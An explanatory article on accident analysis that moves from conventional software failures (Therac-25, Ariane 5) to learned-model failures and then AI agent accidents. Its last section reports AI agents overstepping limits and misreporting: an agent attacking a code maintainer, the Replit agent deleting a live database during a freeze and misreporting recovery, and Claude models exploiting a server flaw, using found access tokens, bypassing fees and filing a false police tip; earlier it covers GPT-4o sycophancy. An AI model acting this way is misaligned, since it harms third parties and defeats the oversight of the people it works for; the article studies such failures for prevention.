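# Accident analysis of AI systems and how their failures differ from those of conventional software

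## What is an AI accident, and how does ordinary software cause accidents?

Accident analysis is the study of how an accident happened, which conditions made it possible and what would prevent another. Engineers developed it for physical machinery and later extended it to machines controlled by software. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds systems whose behaviour nobody wrote out in advance. An AI accident is an unintended event that causes harm and to which an AI system contributed. This excludes misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the system to do harm. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World*, defines an accident as an event involving an unplanned and unacceptable loss. She includes losses of equipment, money and information, so a rocket explosion that injures nobody still counts as an accident.

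"Incident" is a broader term than "accident", and there is no agreed definition of it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts events of "harm or near harm". The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counts only events that led to harm, and legal definitions are often narrower still. Here an incident is any event that caused harm or could have. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm if conditions in the surroundings allow.

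An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers and turns an input, such as a question or a picture, into an output. Training is the automated process that adjusts those numbers until the outputs fit a body of data or score well on a task. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps and chooses its own actions, such as running a command or sending a message. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it instructions and tools and carries out its actions. A transcript is the record of one agent run, including the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its actions and their results. A sandbox is a computing environment that should have no connection to real systems. People write harnesses and sandboxes as they write any other program, so an AI accident can begin in a part of the system that involves no machine learning.

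### From fault to accident

Engineers distinguish three stages in how a defect becomes visible. Suppose a hospital program calculates drug doses at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and reads the weight from an electronic scale. Every scale in the hospital sends the weight in kilograms, and the program never checks the unit. Then one ward buys a scale that sends it in pounds.

The missing check is the fault. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), call a fault dormant until it produces an error, and this one may have lain dormant for years. When a child of 20 kilograms steps on the new scale, the program stores a weight of 44, and this wrong internal value is the error. If the doctor cancels the prescription, the error never has an effect outside the program. It becomes a failure when the program sends the infusion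 pump a dose of 440 milligrams instead of 200.

A pump with that setting is a hazard once it is connected to the child. The event is a near miss if a nurse notices the setting and stops the pump, and an accident if the drug injures the child. Contributing factors are conditions that made the accident more likely or more severe, such as a purchasing office that told no one about the new scale, a pump with no upper limit on the dose, or a nurse with too many patients.

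It is not clear that the code was wrong, because the programmer may have followed a specification, the written description of what the system should do, which stated that all scales send kilograms. Avižienis and colleagues define failure to include both a service that departs from its specification and one whose specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Leveson defines it more narrowly. She holds that a component that meets its stated requirements has not failed, however bad the result, so the dose program did not fail even though the child was harmed. The difference is partly one of vocabulary, but it affects investigations, because an investigator who looks only for a broken part may find none.

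### Random and systematic failure

Physical parts wear out: relays burn out and pipes corrode. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but over many copies and many hours, these random failures settle into a rate that engineers can measure and plan around. Software does not wear out. Every copy of a program contains the same faults from its first day, and a fault causes a failure whenever the exact conditions that activate it occur. Engineers call these systematic failures, and they originate in the design.

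A backup unit gives little protection against a software failure if it runs the same program on the same inputs as the first unit. Let *p* be the probability that a unit fails during a flight. If two units fail independently, the probability of losing both is *p* × *p*, so if each fails once in a thousand flights, both fail on the same flight once in a million. In general, the probability of losing both is *p* multiplied by the probability that the backup fails given that the first unit has failed. For a failure caused by the shared program, that second probability is close to 1, so the pair is almost as likely to fail as a single unit. A column in Communications of the ACM accordingly lists redundancy among the techniques that are of limited use for software.

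The other consequence is that test results for software may no longer apply when its surroundings change. If a system passes 3,000 trials without a failure, a statistician can say with about 95 percent confidence that its true failure rate is below one in a thousand, but only if later use draws on the same mix of situations as the trials. This is often roughly true for a relay. The dose program, however, could process a hundred thousand prescriptions correctly and then get every one wrong on the ward with the new scale, even though its code had not changed. A failure rate for software therefore describes the program together with its surroundings. Tests also reveal only the faults that their conditions trigger. Two well-documented cases show what happens when engineers treat software as if it failed at random.

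### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian state-owned company. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died of their injuries. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, a later retelling, that no authority officially investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner pieced together the main account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits, correspondence and regulators' files.

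The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam of roughly 100 times the usual current at a metal target, and a cone-shaped filter then absorbed much of the output. A turntable held the target and filter at one position for X-ray treatment and, at another, the magnets that spread the electron beam to a safe strength. The machine was dangerous if the strong beam switched on while the turntable was anywhere but in the X-ray position.

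The older Therac-20 guarded against this with independent circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically block the beam unless the parts are in place. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and did not duplicate all of the hardware safeguards. A single programmer had written the software over several years, starting from the code of the even older Therac-6, and AECL also reused routines from the Therac-20. The company's safety analysis in March 1983 left out software faults. The analysts correctly noted that programs do not wear out, but they assumed that computer errors come from faulty hardware or stray particles. They therefore treated computer errors as random failures, although the machine's main danger was systematic faults. They put the probability of "computer selects wrong energy" at one in a hundred billion and gave no justification for the number.

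The first reports of injury met with disbelief. After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, a physicist at the hospital asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it. Engineers called back three days later to say that it could not. After the second accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL could not reproduce the malfunction but suspected a faulty switch on the turntable. It changed the switch design and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn in December 1985, the staff ruled out an overdose partly because of that figure. They X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL wrote to them that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the damage.

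The breakthrough came from two fatal overdoses in Tyler, Texas. On March 21, 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and started the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain, and displayed a dose far below the prescribed one. She pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did after the machine's frequent pauses. The patient had received roughly 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of his prescribed 180. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction and suggested an electrical fault. An outside firm found none, and the machine went back into use on April 7. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction while treating another man, with the same result.

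This time the hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. Leveson and Turner describe how the two repeated the entries until the message appeared, and found that the error depended on typing speed. Earlier tests had failed because the testers typed too slowly, and Hager himself had to practise before he could trigger the error at will. An AECL engineer at first reported that he could not reproduce it, but after Hager explained about the speed, the company produced a similar malfunction on its own machine.

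With a reproducible failure in hand, AECL could trace it through the code. Several routines ran at the same time and communicated through shared variables:

1. The operator enters "x" and the other values, and the cursor reaches the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard routine marks data entry as complete.
2. A routine named Datent reads one byte of a two-byte variable that encodes the type and energy of the beam, loads the settings for X-rays and starts to set the bending magnets, which takes about 8 seconds.
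3. A delay routine, Ptime, runs several times during those 8 seconds. It checks for edits only while a certain flag is set, and it clears that flag at the end of its own first run.
4. The operator changes "x" to "e" and returns to the command line before the 8 seconds are over. Ptime no longer checks, so Datent never registers the change.
5. Another routine reads the other byte of the variable, which now encodes electrons, and turns the turntable to match. Treatment proceeds with X-ray beam settings and an electron turntable.

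Programmers call this a race condition, meaning that the outcome depends on which of several simultaneous processes gets to a shared value first. The screen showed the corrected prescription throughout. As part of its repair, AECL moved the instruction that clears the flag so that it ran after all the magnets were set.

A different fault injured a patient in Yakima in January 1987, before the repair had reached the hospitals. During set-up the software added 1 to a variable on every pass through a routine, and any nonzero value made it check the position of the turntable. The variable was one byte long and could hold nothing above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button at one of those moments. The fault was not random, but it would have looked random to an operator. AECL's engineers again could not reproduce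 the failure. The hospital physicist exposed film with the turntable in the suspected wrong position and got an image that seemed to match the film left under the patient by mistake. AECL then searched the code for a way the machine could have reached that state, and found the overflow. It fixed the fault by setting the variable to a fixed number instead of counting.

The Therac-20 is close to a controlled comparison, because its software contained the same editing fault as the machine in Tyler. When the fault occurred, the Therac-20's hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on, so it blew fuses instead of killing patients. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, fuses blew up to three times a week whenever a new class began, then not at all for months. The physicist there worked out that novices edited the entries in unusual sequences, some of which triggered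 the fault.

Leveson and Turner conclude that the coding error mattered less than the unsafe design around it. They list other contributing factors: no procedure for following up reported incidents, too much confidence in the software, poor engineering practice and unrealistic risk assessments. After the second Yakima accident, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly stopped accepting software corrections alone and required a hardware interlock on the turntable.

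Nobody ever established the software cause of three of the six accidents. The machine kept no audit trail (a running record of its internal states), and AECL told users that its memory had no room for one. Leveson and Turner point out that without such a record, an investigator can always blame a software error on a temporary hardware fault, as AECL had done in Hamilton.

### Ariane 5 Flight 501

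On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. Nobody was hurt. The European and French space agencies appointed the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, which delivered its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), on July 19. The report traces the loss to a single kind of instruction.

The rocket measured its position and movement with an inertial reference system, a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. It carried two with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. A program in each unit converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point format, which can represent very large values, to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number grew too large for the smaller format, and the conversion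 caused an error. The standby unit shut down. The active unit, running the same code and measuring the same motion, shut down about a twentieth of a second later and sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the resulting air loads tore the rocket apart.

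The software came from Ariane 4, where it had never failed in this way. Its engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion might overflow but protected only four, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload under 80 percent and reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a wide margin. That reasoning held for the variable in question on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The calculation served to align the unit before launch and was not needed after liftoff. It ran for about 40 seconds of flight only because Ariane 4 engineers had wanted to be able to restart a late countdown quickly, an option they used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had no use for this feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The board presumed that this decision reflected the view that it was unwise to change software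 that worked.

The shutdown was deliberate. The specification required a unit to stop its processor after any error of this kind so that the backup could take over. That rule is sound for random hardware faults, but here it switched off two healthy units in succession. The supplier had followed the specification, and the board traced the rule to the Ariane programme's habit of addressing only random hardware failures. The board recommended assuming instead that software is faulty until accepted methods show it to be correct.

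Testing could have caught the fault, but the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The full flight simulations used software in place of the real units. The board accepted that the reasons for this substitution were technically valid, but objected to the underlying assumption that earlier use on Ariane 4 had already proved the equipment.

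The investigators had far better evidence than the investigators in Texas had. Radio data from the flight pointed to the reference units within days. Searchers recovered both units, whose memories still held a record of the failure, which the specification required them to store before shutting down. The board found this record consistent with the program code. Engineers also ran the software on the ground with the flight's actual trajectory, and it went through the same chain of events. The board called the technical causes established beyond reasonable doubt.

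### Accidents without a coding error

Programming mistakes explain the Therac-25 accidents only in part and the Ariane 5 failure hardly at all. Leaving the Ariane 5 conversion unprotected was a joint decision, and the inquiry board named "specification and design errors" as the cause. Leveson and Turner thought the Therac-25 accidents were unusual in involving coding errors. They wrote that most computer-related accidents came from errors in the requirements, such as omissions and conditions that nobody had provided for.

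The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which Leveson discusses in *Engineering a Safer World*, shows how incomplete software requirements can cause an accident. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during the descent, the leg sensors produced brief spurious signals, as engineers expected. The software engineers were required to treat such signals as touchdown, so their program shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but the requirements lacked an instruction to ignore the sensors above 40 metres. In another of Leveson's cases, the engineers who programmed a chemical reactor's controls never learned that the water valve had to open before the catalyst valve.

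Leveson first points to the division of labour, in which an expert on autopilots decides what an autopilot should do and explains it to a programmer who lacks that expertise, and some of the information is lost. Software also removes the physical limits that once kept designs simple, so people can easily build a program whose behaviour nobody can work out for all conditions. In the worst cases, nobody understands what the software should do, and making it more reliable only makes it do the wrong thing more consistently.

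It is less certain how many software accidents come from flawed requirements. Leveson's book attributes nearly all serious software accidents of the previous twenty years to them, and in a 2020 column that egdaylight quotes she wrote "virtually all". The numerical evidence she cites in the book is a study by Robyn Lutz of 387 software errors in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, in which the safety-related errors arose mostly from gaps in the requirements and misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. This is weak support for a claim about accidents, because the errors were found in integration and system testing, and earlier checks may already have removed many plain coding mistakes. The category also depends partly on hindsight, since after almost any accident one can name a requirement that would have prevented it. Still, serious accidents have happened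 while every component did what its requirements said, and that narrower claim is enough here.

Reusing software can also cause accidents, because a program's record in one setting is little evidence of how it will perform in another. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem had worked well in a military tanker and that this was sufficient evidence for the airliner. But the subsystem differed in the airliner in ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues see the same confusion in AI, where developers treat a model's benchmark scores as evidence that the system around it is safe. They also dispute that AI is so new that safety engineering has to start afresh.

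The contrast between AI and ordinary software therefore has to lie in what investigators can do after an accident, since ordinary accidents are not all bugs that a more careful programmer would have avoided. Hager could make the Therac-25 fail again once he knew the typing speed, and AECL could then identify the instruction that cleared the flag too early. The Ariane board could compare the code with the specification and see that the supplier had followed it. Even with fixed code, this kind of analysis was not guaranteed. AECL refused to show its users the source code, and in Marietta, where someone had switched off the treatment printout, there was no paper record of the dose.

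## How do failures differ when behaviour is learned from data?

Suppose the hospital in the dosing example replaces its program with a model trained on a million past prescriptions, and the model recommends twice the right dose for a child. An engineer can trace the calculation from input to output and find every multiplication and addition correct. The wrong dose came from the model's weights, the numbers used in the calculation, which the training process set and nobody wrote. The code would run the same way with any other weights, and it contains no faulty instruction like the one that cleared a flag too early in the Therac-25.

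There is also no complete specification to compare the model with. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google point out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that developers need machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot write the desired behaviour as program logic without relying on data. The training examples therefore act as part of the specification. If the past prescriptions included few small children, the model may fit its examples well and still be dangerous on a children's ward. An investigator could look for the fault in the examples, in the score that training maximised or in the decision to use the model for children, and may find contributing factors in all three.

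Learned models vary in how opaque they are. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analyses the hazards of three learned systems, including a linear regression that warns of sepsis in premature babies. A linear regression is a weighted sum, so a person can read its weights one by one, but nobody can do that with a model that generates text or pictures.

### Right and wrong answers from the same weights

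A single wrong answer from a learned system doesn't prove a fault in the way a single Therac-25 overdose did, because developers release learned systems expecting them to be wrong on some share of inputs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how such errors are distributed in language models. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They arranged the questions in 136 groups of four close variants and put each question to 18 models six times.

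The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The team also calculated how likely a model was to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. If a model answers a question correctly *c* times out of six, the probability that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. Five correct answers out of six give 5/15, or one third. A group's score is the product of its four results. The top five models averaged 85.8 percent on this measure, although each had answered correctly at least once in every group.

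If errors were independent, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row with a probability of 0.97¹⁶, or about 61 percent. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster on certain questions. A model fails on a difficult question often but not always, so its errors are neither random like relay failures nor systematic like the Therac-25's. The rates do not apply to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. People also make such mistakes. Human testers working without tools got 90.8 percent of the original questions right.

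### New surroundings and hidden differences

The dose program assumed that weights were in kilograms, and it failed when a ward bought a new scale. Learned systems can fail in the same way when the inputs in use differ from those in training, which researchers call distribution shift. An engineer can notice the kilogram assumption by reading the dose program, but a learned model's assumptions are not written down.

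D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how well image classifiers handle distorted photographs. A standard model labelled 75.9 percent of ordinary test photographs correctly, but 19.7 percent when the same photographs were heavily pixelated. A larger model, trained on far more pictures, fell from 86.2 to 55.5 percent. These figures come from the benchmark's strongest distortions and from models that are now old, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how large it is today.

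Sometimes the training data reward the wrong behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink predicted cancer in the training photographs, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse. But the model is meant to be used before a doctor has judged the lesion, when no ink has been drawn.

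A less obvious problem is underspecification, which means that a training process can produce many models that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. Suppose that a model receives two inputs, *a* and *b*, that are equal in every training example, and that the correct output is always 2*a*. The rules 2*a*, 2*b* and *a* + *b* all fit perfectly, and a test drawn from the same data cannot distinguish them. But if *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, they give 6, 10 and 8.

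To see whether this happens in practice, the team trained the standard image classifier 50 times with the same data and code, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The standard deviation of the 50 copies' accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The team also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. These copies differed more on pictures from a type of camera that was missing from the training data than on the standard test. The team had only 287 pictures from that type of camera, but calculated that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.007).

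This makes the cause of a failure harder to identify. If one copy of the retinal model fails at a clinic with the new camera, another copy trained with the same data and code might have passed, even though the two differ only in their random seed. It makes little sense to call the seed the fault, because it is an arbitrary number. It would be more useful for an investigation to report that nobody tested the model on that camera. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend separate tests for every behaviour that the ordinary score does not guarantee.

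### Entanglement

Programmers divide ordinary software into parts so that they can change one without disturbing the others. Training works against this because it adjusts the weights to all the inputs together. Sculley and colleagues call the result entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In one of their examples, a model takes a slightly miscalibrated signal from another system, and training compensates for the error. When the team in charge of that system corrects the signal, the model's predictions get worse.

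A plain English instruction to a language model can have side effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026 in Claude Code, a programming agent that runs on the company's Claude models. The newest model was wordy, so engineers added an instruction to keep the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal tests showed no harm, but together with other changes to the instructions, the limit made the model's code worse. The engineers discovered this by deleting instructions one line at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. They removed the limit four days after releasing it.

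### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

A more serious case began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later and explained the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

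OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This is plausible because, if the total reward is a weighted sum, adding a term reduces the relative influence of the others even when their weights stay the same.

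OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. No test before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the test and trial results. The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to please people too much would do well in it.

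This is the developer's own account, written within a week of the rollback. OpenAI did not report retraining the model with each change removed in turn, a test that would have shown how much each contributed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, simply said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### Why a rerun can give a different answer

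The Therac-25 investigation depended on making the machine fail again. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, even if nobody has changed anything. One reason is that randomness is deliberately included in how it generates text. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the answer should be the same every time.

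In practice, a language model's output is often not deterministic, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which researchers gave Qwen3-235B, a model with publicly available weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most frequent of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

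The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In a common number format, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and to save time the software splits up long sums differently for batches of different sizes. A busy server may therefore add the same numbers in a different order from a quiet one. The difference is tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

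Thinking Machines found that when a model generates text, exactly the same batch gives exactly the same output. The variation therefore does not come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. When the researchers rewrote the code so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten code was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42, even after some optimisation.

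Both answers about Feynman's birthplace are correct, so a different answer is not necessarily a worse one. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that such differences can also change how often a model is right. The number and version of the processors affect the output too, especially in models that reason in writing before they answer, because a small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning.

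So a correct answer on the second attempt does not rule out the model as the cause of the first failure. The operator in Tyler could at least remember what she had typed, but a user of a language model cannot know how many other users' requests were in the same batch.

### Three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, users of Claude began complaining that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

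From August 5, a routing error sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests. A routine load-balancing change at Anthropic on August 29 made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of requests. After one request went to the wrong server, the same user's next request was likely to go there too, so some people had a much worse experience than others.

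The second bug, from August 25, was a wrong setting that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. People who asked questions in English could get Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

The third bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the processor. Anthropic used an approximate method to pick out the most probable tokens quickly, and the bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and models. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug. Engineers removed the workaround in late August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed the bug in one model, Claude Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the bug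 in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

These were ordinary software faults, and engineers eventually traced them to a setting or a piece of code. The company's tests had missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the complaints contradicted each other because each bug affected different platforms at different rates.

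The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic would have looked much the same to a user, because both services kept returning answers but the answers were worse. The tests had looked good in both cases. Training had changed the behaviour of OpenAI's model, whereas the faults at Anthropic lay in the systems around the model. A user's report that the model has got worse therefore doesn't identify the cause. One way to narrow down the cause is to run the same weights on a system known to work. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working installations from broken ones.

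This did not prevent a similar episode in spring 2026, when users again reported that Claude had got worse. The three causes were the word limit in Claude Code, a lower default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers, and a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, so that it continued to work without a record of why it had made its previous choices. Anthropic's tests again failed to reproduce the problems at first, and the company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the deletions. Afterwards it gave the faulty code to its newest model, which found the bug by reading it, a method that could not have found GPT-4o's sycophancy because that behaviour was learned in training.

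### Failures without an alarm

When a number in Ariane 5's reference unit grew too large, the computer registered an error and shut down. A language model performs the same kinds of operations whether its answer is true or false. When the answer is false, nothing in the software registers an error, which engineers call a silent failure.

The best evidence on how often a commercial AI service produces invalid output without reporting an error comes from Microsoft. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used the company's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. They compared hundreds of thousands of incidents involving generative AI, meaning models that produce text or other content, with an equal number from other cloud services. They also sorted a smaller set of severe incidents by hand according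 to symptom, cause and repair. In 14.5 percent of these severe incidents, the service reported no error but the output was invalid. The rest were slow or unavailable services (49.8 percent) and failed deployments (35.7 percent).

People rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7 percent for other services. False alarms from the monitors were also more common for generative AI, at 11.0 percent compared with 3.8 percent. Repairs took about 1.7 times as long on average, although the paper gives 1.83 elsewhere. Microsoft does not publish the actual times, so the 1.7 figure comes from averages of 1.12 and 0.65 units on the paper's own scale.

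Machine learning does not explain all of this. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of their monitors from other kinds of service. Better monitoring could narrow the gap, although Sidhu and colleagues argue that some failures, especially those that affect many people slightly, will be discovered only if those people report them.

The causes were mostly familiar from conventional software:

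| Cause of severe incidents | Share |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as worn-out processors or network faults | 27.2% |
| Configuration | 24.5% |
| Bugs in code | 21.5% |
| Incorrect use by customers | 14.1% |
| Mistakes by operators | 12.7% |

Chen and colleagues found that several of these causes could produce the same symptom. Gibberish, for instance, can come from a faulty processor, but unexpected output in general may also come from a wrong setting, a bug or misuse. Engineers under time pressure often treated the symptom first. They resolved only 7.6 percent of the severe incidents by changing code, although bugs had caused about three times that share.

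None of the five categories covers behaviour that a model learned in training. Perhaps such behaviour rarely led to a severe incident at Microsoft before 2024, or perhaps on-call engineers recorded the causes they knew how to repair. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o would not have fitted any of them, because its servers were working and the change in its behaviour came from training.

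## What changes when the system selects its own actions?

Suppose the hospital replaces its dosing model with an agent that can use the pharmacy's ordering program. A doctor asks it to get every prescription on the children's ward approved by eight in the morning. The ordering program rejects one because the dose exceeds the limit for a single order. The agent splits the dose into two orders, which the program accepts, and a nurse gives the child both.

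The agent caused the harm by splitting the order, a step that was not part of any program before the agent took it. Someone reading the Therac-25's code, by contrast, could in principle have found its faults. Nobody had tested splitting the order either, and testers can try only a tiny share of what an agent might do. If an agent chooses among ten actions at each step, a run of 20 steps can go 10²⁰ different ways.

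The dose limit also failed in an unfamiliar way. Most ordinary programs stop or repeat the same request when they receive an error message, but an agent may look for another way to finish the task. The obstacle can even be a person. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case in which an autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

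A more capable agent can find more of these routes. A weaker one might not have thought of splitting the order and would have left the prescription for the doctor to sort out. The agent's ability contributed to this accident, whereas engineers usually expect a more capable component to make accidents less likely. Some harmful actions take very little ability, though, such as deleting a database.

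### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it deleted his production database, which held the live system's data. SFist (2025) reports that the agent had also disregarded an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

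The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it anyway, and LatestLY reproduces a post in which he confirms that the rollback function worked. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), nevertheless lists permanent data loss. Lemkin also complained, according to NDTV, that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and reports.

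When asked to explain its actions, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model generates explanations of its past actions in the same way as any other text, and because this agent had already been wrong about the rollback.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a postmortem. Over a weekend, the company began automatically separating development and production databases so that an agent working on new code could not reach live data. It also announced a mode in which the agent can plan changes without making any. Separating the databases would have prevented the accident whatever action the agent selected, but it does not explain why the agent acted despite the freeze.

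### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes cases in which the company's Claude models did things on real websites that nobody had intended, including on some sites of US government agencies. Many of the cases come from evaluations, and Junghwan Park (2026) explains why in a Korean summary for the PyTorchKR forum. Some tests require a model to find obscure information on the web, which is hard to simulate, so developers normally run them on the live internet.

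In one case, Claude Mythos Preview needed an online tool at a university for a scientific analysis and could not reach it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) sets out what the model did next:

1. It found a script on the university's server that returned any file a visitor asked for.
2. It used the script to copy the script's own code.
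3. It found an injection flaw in that code, which means that the server could mistake a visitor's input for a command and carry it out.
4. It used the flaw to run commands on the server.

In another case, Claude Mythos 5 found access tokens, which work like passwords, in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map. During a statistics project, it obtained a state agency's data without paying the fee. Several models used link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of web addresses. When a practice version of a form would not open, a model went to the real one. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) also reports that Claude agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form and that the department processed none of them.

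Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction when it should stop. The best-known case does not fit that description well, because nothing had blocked the model. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, it landed on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, with a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page described no suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone.

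The police found the tip among the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, ten weeks later, and told the department on October 7 or 8. The police called the delay unacceptable.

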